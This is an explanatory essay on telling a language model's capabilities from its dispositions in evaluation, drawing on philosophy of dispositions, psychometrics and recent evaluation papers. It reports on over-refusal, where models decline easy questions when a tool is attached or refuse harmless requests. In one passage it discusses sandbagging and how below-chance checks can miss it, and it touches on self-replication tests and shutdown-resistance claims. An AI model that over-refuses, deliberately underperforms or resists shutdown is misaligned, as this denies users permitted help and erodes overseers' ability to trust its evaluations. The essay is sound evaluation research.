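# Where the line between capability and disposition blurs in language models

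## What capability and disposition mean for a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Evaluators distinguish a model's capabilities from its dispositions. A capability is something the model would reliably succeed at if its output were aimed at the task. A disposition is what the model tends to do when it has several options. For example, whether a model can write a working computer virus is a question of capability, while whether it writes one for a stranger who asks is a question of disposition. Capability is also called "ability", and disposition is also called "inclination" or, more usually among evaluators, "propensity".

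A transcript shows only what a model did, not why. Suppose a user asks Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a question whose answer is "an anemometer", the instrument that measures wind speed, and the model replies that it can only provide weather information. The model may be unable to answer because it did not learn the word in training. The developer then has to add something, such as more training data or a reference work for the model to search. Alternatively, training may have given the model a habit of declining questions like this one. (Such a habit need not involve anything like a will.) In that case, more data about weather instruments would not help, and the developer should change the training that produced the habit. The prompt may also have been unclear, and a clearer instruction would fix the problem without any change to the model.

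The reply comes from an experiment in *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which put 500 easy questions to six models under several conditions. In one condition the model had only the question. In another it also had access to an external tool that was related to the subject but useless for the question, such as a unit converter alongside "How many metres are in one kilometre?" Across the six models, accuracy was 98.2% without the tool (2,945 of 3,000 answers) and 63.5% with it. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%.

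So inability doesn't explain the drop, at least for Flash-Lite on these questions, and neither do wasted tool calls. Flash-Lite lost 380 answers that it had previously given correctly, but it called the tool in only 39 of its 500 trials, so at least 341 of the losses occurred in trials without a tool call.

It is harder to choose between the other two explanations, a badly put request and an inclination. When the researchers added one sentence about the tool's scope to the standing instructions, Flash-Lite's accuracy recovered to 64.4%, which looks like the effect of fixing a badly put request. But Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present and without the extra sentence, so the models must differ in how they respond to an unclear request. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer, which is close to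 an inclination. Both explanations fit the data, and a developer could change either the instruction or the training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran each question only once per condition, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer systems.

### Two kinds of dispositional property

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositional because they concern what would happen under certain conditions. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. The entry lists "ability", "capability" and "tendency" among the words philosophers have used for this broad idea or something close to it.

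Capabilities and dispositions in the evaluators' sense both fit the pattern of a condition and a result. For a capability, the condition is that the output aims at the task, and the result is success. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin defend an account of this kind in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), where a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Much of the paper develops a meaning of "tried" that fits a program. For a disposition, the condition is a situation that leaves several courses of action open, and the result is whichever one the model usually takes.

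The simple analysis has a well-known problem. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile and say that the packing masks its fragility. Some philosophers disagree and say the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. In the anemometer case, the useless tool corresponds to the packing, and Flash-Lite's knowledge corresponds to the glass's fragility. An assessor can describe the case either way as long as the conditions are explicit. It is true both that Flash-Lite can name an anemometer and that it often fails on questions like that when a weather tool is attached.

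The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) makes a related distinction using the example of a tennis player. A trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with everything she needs. Claims about what a model can do are usually about general ability. A company deciding whether to rely on a particular product needs to know what the model can do with that product's instructions and tools, which is closer to specific ability.

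That entry also reserves the word "ability" for agents, beings that act. Harding and Sharadin avoid the question of whether language models are agents. People already say that the human visual system "is able to" determine the colour of an object under different lighting, without taking it for an agent.

### How training and prompting shape a model

The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Harding and Sharadin count only the function as the model. They treat the rule for picking tokens, the instructions a company places ahead of the user's message, and any filters or tools as background conditions. By this definition, the same model can behave very differently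 in two products.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so pretraining supplies much of what a model can do. It also exposes the model to all kinds of writing, including errors stated with confidence. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions, so it may well follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer.

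Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from people's judgements of which reply is better. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a further stage for these models that typically combines selected examples of worked reasoning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Their post-training improves their results on hard problems as well as changing their manner, so the rule of thumb that pretraining gives a model its abilities and post-training its inclinations has limits.

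Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples, which changes its parameters. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. In elicitation, evaluators use both, along with extra tools and different ways of picking tokens, to bring out behaviour that a plain request does not. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

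Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can average the points for requests that the model declines, do the same for requests that it answers, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in that space along which refusing varies. Researchers can then push the activity along this direction and see whether the model refuses more often. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some feature from the activity, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

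Such tools do not automatically separate "cannot" from "will not". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals from ignorance and refusals on safety grounds share a dominant direction, although what the researchers extracted from safety refusals transferred better to ignorance refusals than the reverse. Someone who knew only that the shared direction was active would know that a refusal was likely, but not whether it came from ignorance or safety concerns.

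### Competence and performance

Linguistics has a version of this problem. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. Native English speakers know the grammar, but they sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses because of lapses in attention or limits on working memory.

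The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, arguing that researchers too readily take a machine's odd errors as proof that it lacks some human capacity. His examples from psychology show how to check whether a capacity is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers show them an object floating without support, a test that doesn't depend on their clumsy hands, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to speak, which might be because of its vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He still failed to acquire its grammar. Removing an obstacle to performance can therefore reveal a competence, as it did in the babies, or confirm a gap, as it did in the chimpanzee.

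Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without the word "knowledge", so that it applies to language models without treating them as people. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a given test. They discuss an experiment by Hu and Frank in which models often did worse when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence than when measured by the probability they assigned to each. Having to state a judgement is an extra task demand, a feature of the situation that makes success harder but has little to do with tracking grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a similar case in which a base model could not reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about false beliefs, although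 the probabilities it assigned to the possible completions suggested that it had the relevant competence.

The distinction only partly helps with Flash-Lite. It separates a missing competence from one that failed to show, but it does not distinguish between the reasons a competence might fail to show. Millière and Rathkopf's examples include a student who needs pen and paper for a sum and an animal that fails a mirror test because it has no motivation to remove the mark on its body. These cases are different for someone assessing risk. Pen and paper remove a task demand, whereas the animal needs an incentive, which makes a behaviour more attractive without making it any easier.

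### Maximal and typical performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach separated tests of maximal performance from measures of typical behaviour, a distinction that deals directly with motivation. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) still treats this as one of the most common ways of classifying tests. People taking an intelligence test are asked to do as well as they can on questions with correct answers, whereas people filling in a personality questionnaire are asked what they would commonly do, and there is rarely a correct answer.

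Capability and disposition can differ within a single trait. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, describe a moderately talkative person who, with enough reason to be outgoing, outdoes someone who is usually far more talkative. They also cite a pooled estimate of 0.42 for the correlation between typical and maximal performance at work, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly, so how well people do at their best is a poor guide to how well they usually do.

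Their main argument is that ability tests and personality tests each partly measure what the other is meant to measure. When the stakes are low, an ability test partly measures willingness to make an effort, and people with more cognitive ability are better at following an instruction to "fake good" on a personality test. Clinicians therefore add short checks of effort, one kind of which looks for scores well below chance. Guessing on 100 questions with four options each yields about 25 correct answers, and a score of 5 is very hard to reach without knowing the answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this check to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. When told to underperform, the small models in that study mostly did not score below chance. They favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score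 near chance does not rule out sandbagging.

A test of maximal performance needs the test-taker's full effort, which examiners usually get by attaching consequences to the score, such as a university place. A language model's score has no such consequences for the model, so evaluators use elicitation instead, and they can rarely be sure that they have tried hard enough.

### Separate tests for capability and propensity

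Separate testing of capability and disposition took shape in work on severe risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed two families of tests. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or manipulating people. Alignment evaluations would test whether it had the propensity to use such capabilities harmfully. The paper also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is badly aligned. A developer can apply this cautious rule without knowing anything about the model's dispositions.

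A team at the Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and keep themselves running, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity to be harder to test than capability. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They also saw that the two categories overlap. The ability to pursue goals effectively is partly a capability, but pursuing them more single-mindedly than the developer intended is an alignment failure.

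A capability test today has a fairly settled anatomy, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. It names a capability, picks tasks to stand for it, fixes the exact system and its settings, turns each task into a prompt, and scores the output against a standard of success. More careful tests also rate how difficult each task is. A common model then gives the chance of success as

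$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. With a = 1, a system exactly equal to the task succeeds half the time, one two points above it 88% of the time, and one two points below it 12%. More ability never hurts.

A stronger propensity can make a model perform worse. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option is best on average, because the average winnings are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A system that is too risk-seeking picks the 1% chance, and one that is too risk-averse picks the certain 10 dollars. Success requires a level of risk aversion within a band, which the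 researchers model by multiplying a curve that rises at the band's lower edge by one that falls at its upper edge. They keep the questions easy so that wrong answers reflect propensity more than inability, and they instruct each model to lean towards one extreme or the other to see whether the measured propensity changes accordingly. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. This first study covered four propensities, including introversion and a willingness to make claims about things the system does not know. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides scoring guides and questions for further studies.

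Many propensity tests in use are less careful. They report how often a model shows some behaviour across a mixed set of prompts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that when some prompts are harder than others, this rate mixes inclination with ability and refusal. A model that keeps choosing the 10 dollars may be cautious, or it may be bad at working out averages. Like the developer with the anemometer question, anyone who reads such a result has to decide what a behaviour, or its absence, is evidence of.

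## Choosing a test for which of the two a behaviour shows

Three accounts offer tests for whether a behaviour shows a capability or a disposition. Harding and Sharadin would check whether the model succeeds when its output is aimed at the task. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, would check whether the behaviour responds to changes that make success harder or to changes that make the behaviour more attractive. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues would check whether more of the trait always helps or a model can have too much of it. These tests often produce the same result, but they can differ on the same model, and all of them mislead if the assessor is vague about what is being tested.

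### What to fix before testing

Before running any test, an assessor should write down the behaviour, the conditions and the system.

Testing a behaviour requires a standard of success, and a careless standard can make an ability seem to appear or disappear. Harding and Sharadin report that GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because the newer version formatted its code differently and the scoring rule did not handle the new format.

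The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, the tools available and how much the model may write before it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds the way the software splits text into tokens and any limits on the form of the output. All of these affect results, and how widely to vary them depends on the claim. To support a claim about what a model can do, the assessor needs to try many different prompts and settings. If the claim is about a customer-service product that lets users choose only from a fixed menu of questions, testing those questions is enough.

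The answer can depend on which system is tested. If someone drops a protective box with a glass inside and the glass survives, the test has measured the glass and the box together. Voudouris and colleagues use this comparison to separate several things that people call "the model", each with its own capabilities and dispositions: the bare mathematical function, the function with its standing instructions and safety filters, the same system in conversation with users, and the full product with search tools and fact-checkers.

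Suppose a bare model writes a convincing phishing email in response to 90 of 100 requests, and a filter stops 88 of those 90 before the user sees them. The product then delivers phishing emails on 2% of requests, while the model writes them on 90%. The 2% matters to a company deciding whether to sell access to the product, but a company deciding whether to publish the model's parameters should look at the 90%, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model behind a filter that never fails keeps its general ability but lacks the ability to produce the harmful output in that particular deployment. Real filters sometimes fail and let harmful output through, so Voudouris and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations look closely at the bare model as well as the system that users meet.

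Sometimes the system being tested includes people. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps a group of people with a dangerous task, such as hacking into a computer. The result depends on the group's size, skills and motivation, and on whether its members know any jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's training to refuse certain requests. An assessor who reports the result as a property of the model alone is therefore mistaken.

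The boundary between a model and its conditions is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest that anything that stays the same in every evaluation may count as part of the model, and anything that varies is a condition. By this rule, a company that always runs its model with the same elaborate set of tools can treat the model and tools as one system.

### Whether the model succeeds when its output is aimed at the task

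Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use a simple definition of capability, on which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. By this definition, coincidental successes also count. For example, a model that replies "57" to the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" has given the correct sum without doing the addition.

Coincidences of this kind occur in real evaluations. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that a few crude rules, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share enough words, explained much of its score. When they wrote examples where those rules give the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

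Harding and Sharadin add a condition to exclude coincidences. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. They count a model as "trying" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at X.

They also propose a way to check whether an output is aimed at X. The output should change when the assessor changes something in the input that matters to X (sensitivity) and stay the same when the assessor changes something that does not (insensitivity). If X is addition, the output should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

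| Prompt | Reply | Reply after changing 23 to 24 | Reply after changing "+" to "plus" | Aimed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57 | No: it should have changed with the sum |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | Perhaps 52 | Perhaps 59 | No: it should not have changed with the wording |

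An attempt does not have to succeed. A model that consistently replies "56" to 23 + 34 and "57" to 24 + 34, however the question is worded, is trying to add and getting it wrong. The protocol that Harding and Sharadin build on this check has five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing X, and write many questions that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each.
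3. Put every question to the model.
4. Using a check chosen in advance, such as the one above, discard the outputs that are not aimed at X.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. If there is no such set, conclude that it cannot.

The fourth step can change a result greatly. Suppose a model receives 200 chemistry questions, declines 150 and gets 48 of the other 50 right. Its conventional score would be 24%, but under the protocol it is 96%, because declined questions do not count as attempts. However, the 50 it attempted may have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin therefore trust a result less the more outputs the assessor has discarded, and they warn against claims about a whole subject when the model attempts questions on only a narrow part of it.

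The protocol also helps explain what different elicitation methods do. A few worked examples in the prompt make it clearer which task to attempt, so more outputs count as attempts. Asking the model to reason step by step affects how often its attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, on this account, mostly changes how often the model makes an attempt. For example, a model trained not to produce hate speech rarely attempts to, but it would probably succeed if it did.

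The check is hard to apply to translation, because almost any change to the input changes the correct output, leaving few if any irrelevant details to vary. It also cannot distinguish between two aims that lead to the same outputs in every condition, so we cannot always tell from behaviour which aim the model has.

A more serious problem arises if training works perfectly, so that a model never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the conditional analysis credits it with the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this seems wrong, since most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a human version of the problem in 1968. Someone with a phobia of red sweets cannot bring himself to reach for one. He would get the sweet if he tried, but he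 cannot try, so it seems false that he can take it. Some philosophers now define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster's *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) argues that this approach shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

Harding and Sharadin amend the account, drawing on work on human ability. They propose that a model can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X if it tried that action. For a model that only writes text, they measure availability by the total probability it gives to outputs that count as performing the action. The perfectly trained model gives hate speech almost no probability, so it lacks the ability on the amended account.

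This gives the intuitive answer but has a serious drawback. How likely a model is to produce some output in a given situation is roughly what evaluators mean by its propensity, so the amendment makes capability depend on disposition. An assessor who adopts it can no longer describe a model as able but extremely disinclined. The original version looks more useful for someone concerned with misuse, because a little further training may be enough to make the model attempt the task again.

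In practice, an assessor would see only that no prompt had produced an attempt, and complete inability can look much the same. A model that knows nothing about addition and replies with arbitrary numbers fails the insensitivity condition on every sum, so the protocol discards all of its outputs, just as it discards every refusal from the perfectly trained model. The protocol works best for models that make a fair number of attempts. For models that make very few, Harding and Sharadin suggest applying the standard of success to the model's internal states instead of its replies.

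### Whether demands or incentives change the behaviour

The discarded outputs are the interesting ones for a developer who wants to know why a model declined. Voudouris and colleagues have an account that covers them. They describe capabilities and propensities by the same function:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

To test whether a behaviour shows a capability or a propensity, the assessor keeps the system fixed, varies the features of the situation and records how often the behaviour occurs. The assessor has measured a capability if the probability of the behaviour varies with the task demands, and a propensity if it varies with the incentives.

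Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of a capability. The behaviour is giving the correct final answer, and the demands are the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve showing how success varies with these demands, or a summary of it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. An average score on a mixed set of problems is much less informative. They compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts in it, and reporting 62.5% because five of the eight responded.

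The assessor has to measure a task's demands independently of how models perform on it. Evaluators often estimate a question's difficulty from how many models fail it, which makes "difficult" mean little more than "often failed". A model's estimated ability can then change when evaluators add or remove other models, even though the model itself is the same.

Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. The incentives are how well the user justifies the request morally, how urgent the user's need seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. But the behaviour they specify is giving advice that the rules forbid, which a perfectly honest system might also do. The label doesn't match the behaviour, even in an illustration written to show careful measurement, so it helps to write the behaviour down first.

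The account has trouble when one feature is both a demand and an incentive. A time limit makes a long calculation harder, and it also makes a quick guess more attractive. A hint in the prompt can make the answer easier to find, and can also make it more attractive to go along with whoever gave the hint. The function has the same form in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which it is, and the label comes from the assessor's theory of the feature. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that demands and incentives may not be the only categories, and mention time for deliberation, ambiguity in the prompt and the availability of tools as possible further dimensions.

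An assessor can often split a mixed feature into parts and vary each part separately. For a time limit, the harness can impose a real cap on how much working the model writes without the prompt mentioning it, and the prompt can stress that time is short without any real cap. Suppose the model's accuracy comes out as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Prompt does not mention time | Prompt says time is short |
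|---|---|---|
| Unlimited working | 90% | 80% |
| Capped working | 70% | 60% |

The cap lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points whether or not the prompt mentions time, and mentioning time lowers it by 10 points whether or not there is a cap. The assessor can then attribute two thirds of the total loss to the demand and one third to the incentive. But if accuracy in the bottom right cell were 40%, the total loss would be 50 points. Twenty of those points would appear only when the cap and the mention of time were both present, so no calculation could divide them between capability and propensity.

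A useful way to test how a model responds to hints is to add a wrong hint to questions it almost always gets right. The model can answer these questions without help, so a large drop in accuracy is unlikely to reflect their difficulty.

Splitting does not help with every feature. The weather tool in the Flash-Lite experiment seems to have changed what the request appeared to be, and was not clearly a demand or an incentive. The statement that time is short could work the same way if the model took it as a request for a brief reply. In such cases, reporting a change in how the model interpreted the task is more accurate than forcing the feature into either category.

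Voudouris and colleagues present a framework with illustrations rather than an experiment. They say the field does not yet know which features make problems hard for language models or which cues bring out deception. An assessor can use the framework to decide what to vary and how to interpret the result, but the list of demands and incentives for a particular behaviour remains a hypothesis.

### Whether more is always better

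Romero-Alvarado and colleagues look at the shape of the curve instead: whether it keeps rising, as for a capability, or falls again beyond an ideal band. The capability formula given earlier, written with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) and with a as the slope, is one-sided:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

For a propensity θ and a task whose ideal band runs from b<sub>l</sub> to b<sub>u</sub>, the two-sided formula is

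$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))$$

where r is half the width of the band and

$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a' r)^2}$$

The first logistic term lowers the chance of success when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. The plain product of the two terms never reaches 1, and it falls furthest short for narrow bands. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money. If a red pot contains 100 dollars and a blue one 101 dollars, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is narrow. If the blue pot contains 200 dollars, the band is wider. In both cases, a system whose preference falls in the middle of the band should succeed every time. The multiplier A ensures this, and the adjusted slope a′, which is steeper for narrow bands, keeps the chance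 of success near 0.5 at the edges.

Take a band from −2 to 2 and a slope of 1. Then r is 2, a′ is e<sup>0.5</sup> or about 1.65, and A is about 1.075. The chance of success at four levels of the propensity is:

| θ | Calculation | P(success) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.075 × σ(3.30) × σ(3.30) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.075 × σ(4.95) × σ(1.65) | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.075 × σ(6.59) × σ(0) | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.075 × σ(8.24) × σ(−1.65) | 0.17 |

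The curve is symmetrical, so a model at −3 does as badly as a model at 3. The value at the edge of the band is slightly above 0.5, and with a slope of 1 it lies between 0.5 and about 0.57, whatever the width of the band.

The two-sided formula approaches the one-sided formula as the upper edge of the band moves towards infinity and the lower edge stays fixed. The half-width r grows without limit, so 1/r approaches 0, e<sup>1/r</sup> approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. The product a′r also grows without limit, so σ(a′r) and A both approach 1. The second logistic term approaches 1 as well, because b<sub>u</sub> is far above θ. This leaves σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)), the formula for a capability of difficulty b<sub>l</sub>. In the worked example, a model at θ = 3 has a 0.17 chance of success when the upper edge is at 2 and a 0.83 chance when it is at 4. The one-sided formula gives 0.99.

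So in this model a capability is a trait that nobody can have too much of, which does not always match ordinary usage. If the assessor removes the lower edge instead of the upper one, less of the trait is always better. A tendency to comply has that shape on a set of clearly harmful requests, since any compliance is a failure. Reversing the scale turns "less compliance" into "more restraint" and gives the formula for a capability, yet most people would still call restraint a disposition. A one-sided curve on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a capability. The assessor also needs to look for tasks on which more of the trait would do harm, such as harmless requests that an overly restrained model declines.

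#### What the experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 350 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity and had GPT-4.1 estimate each question's ideal band using a scoring guide that ran from −3 to 3. Each model answered first with no instructions about the propensity, then under seven standing instructions that ranged from an absolute preference in one direction to the same in the other. They then calculated the value of θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

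Steerability, the correlation between the instructed level of a propensity and the measured level, was 0.9 or higher for 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, as only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 and Nemotron scored 0.12. These results are good evidence that the method detects a propensity when there is one. They are weaker evidence about the models' own propensities, because the instructions spelled out how to choose. For example, one instruction required the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as an average payoff more than twice as large.

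Some results were hard to interpret as inclinations. Llama 3.2, a small model, stayed on the cautious side of the scale for answering beyond its knowledge even when instructed to do the opposite. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that it may have resisted the instructions or may have lacked the capability to follow them, and a test of disposition should be able to tell which. With no instructions, the same model scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is far more risk-seeking than any score it got when told to seek risk. It may have picked the largest sum on offer without working out the averages, in which case the method would record a failure of arithmetic as risk-seeking.

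The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict success on questions not designed to measure them. They used six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and a law school admission test, and a partly different set of twelve models. For each model, they trained one predictor on ratings of the capabilities each question demands and another on those ratings plus ratings for three propensities. They compared the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

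When the predictors had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When a whole benchmark was held out, the gain was 0.019, and ten of the twelve models showed an improvement. A gain of 0.019 means about 19 more correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure. It may be small because most exam questions depend little on risk aversion or introversion, but it appears on unfamiliar tasks, where prediction is most useful.

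*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. One language model wrote each question to fit an intended band, and another estimated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This shows that the materials are fairly consistent, but there is no independent measurement of where the bands lie. Each intended band extends to one end of the scale, either −3 or 3, so a single question can detect too much of a propensity or too little, but not both. An assessor must combine questions of both kinds to find the ideal band. The researchers expect others to propose new traits for the battery and warn that some may turn out to be capabilities.

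### Answering beyond one's knowledge under all three tests

Some models answer confidently when they do not know the answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call this tendency ultracrepidarianism and treat it as a propensity. Yet the 18 capabilities in their predictors include "Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns", the ability to recognise where one's knowledge ends. A model may answer too readily because it cannot tell that it does not know, or because it can tell and answers anyway.

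Two invented models each receive 100 questions, every one with a short passage. Only half of the passages contain the answer. When asked just the questions, Model A gives a definite answer to all 100. When the developer adds a sentence asking it to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the answer, Model A answers 44 of the 50 answerable questions correctly and identifies 45 of the 50 unanswerable ones. Model B replies "unanswerable" to 25 of the answerable questions and 25 of the unanswerable ones, with or without the added sentence.

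In the conditional analysis, the capability is telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the assessor tests for it by deleting the sentence that contains the answer. Without the added instruction, the deletion never leads Model A to reply "unanswerable", so its outputs are not aimed at telling the questions apart and the assessor discards them. With the instruction, its outputs are aimed at this, and it succeeds on 89 of 100. Model A therefore has the capability, and it invented answers because it was not trying. Deleting the sentence does not change how often Model B declines under either prompt, so the assessor discards all its outputs and cannot say whether it is unable or is not trying.

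To apply the demand and incentive account, the assessor keeps the added sentence and makes further changes. Suppose Model A, which invented answers to 5 of the 50 unanswerable questions, invents 20 when the passages contain tempting near misses, such as the wrong person's birth date, and 15 when the user says that a report is due today and needs a name. The near misses are a demand and the pressure is an incentive, so the account attributes the behaviour to both a limited capability and a propensity. The conditional analysis is more favourable to Model A because it requires success under only one set of conditions and on the questions the assessor happened to choose. Suppose Model B can tell answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly when each passage is cut to a single sentence, and that pressure makes no difference. Its problem is then one of capability, because it loses track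 of what longer passages contain.

Suppose the ideal-band model uses a band of −1 to 3 for the answerable questions, where the danger is excessive caution, and −3 to 1 for the unanswerable ones, where the danger is overconfidence. With a slope of 1, a propensity of 0 gives a 0.90 chance of success on both kinds, close to Model A's results with the added sentence. Without the sentence, Model A fails every unanswerable question, so only a propensity well above 1 fits. Under the ideal-band model, then, Model A has a disposition to answer too readily, which the added sentence corrects. No propensity fits Model B's results. A value of −1 would explain why it gets only about half of the answerable questions right, but would also predict success on nearly all of the unanswerable ones. An assessor who looked only at the estimated propensity, and not at how well it fitted the data, would miss this.

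| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Able, but does not try without the added sentence | No verdict, because there are no attempts |
| Demands and incentives | Limited capability and a propensity | Limited capability |
| Ideal band | A disposition to answer too readily | No level of the propensity fits |

Both capability and disposition also seem necessary to explain the behaviour of real models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran a similar test with 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, on models instructed to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, to the 18 capability ratings raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 for the overcautious versions, from 0.673 to 0.689 for the neutral ones and from 0.670 to 0.689 for the overconfident ones. The capability ratings already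 covered calibration, so the propensity rating added information they lacked. For GPT-4o with overconfident instructions, however, adding it lowered the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.613.

Different decisions call for different verdicts on Model A. A developer who wants fewer invented answers can start with the added sentence, since the conditional analysis shows that Model A has the ability. A hospital that plans to use Model A on long patient records, where near misses are common and staff are in a hurry, should give more weight to the demand and incentive results, because the 89 correct replies came from easier passages and unhurried users. The added sentence would not help Model B, which needs shorter passages or better training in reading long ones.

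## Judging whether a refusal means "cannot" or "will not"

Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards refusals, but a developer still has to find out whether a refusal comes from ignorance or from a policy the model learned in training. The wording often doesn't show which, since "I can't help with that" fits either cause.

### Matching the refused request

Suppose a user asks for the lethal dose of a new veterinary sedative in dogs, and the model declines. It may know nothing about the drug, or it may have learned to avoid questions about lethal doses. An assessor can find out which by changing one thing at a time. The assessor first supplies the knowledge by adding the manufacturer's data sheet to the original question. The assessor then removes the suspected trigger by asking, without the data sheet, for the maximum recommended dose, which is on the same sheet. The assessor runs each version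 many times and compares how often the model answers correctly.

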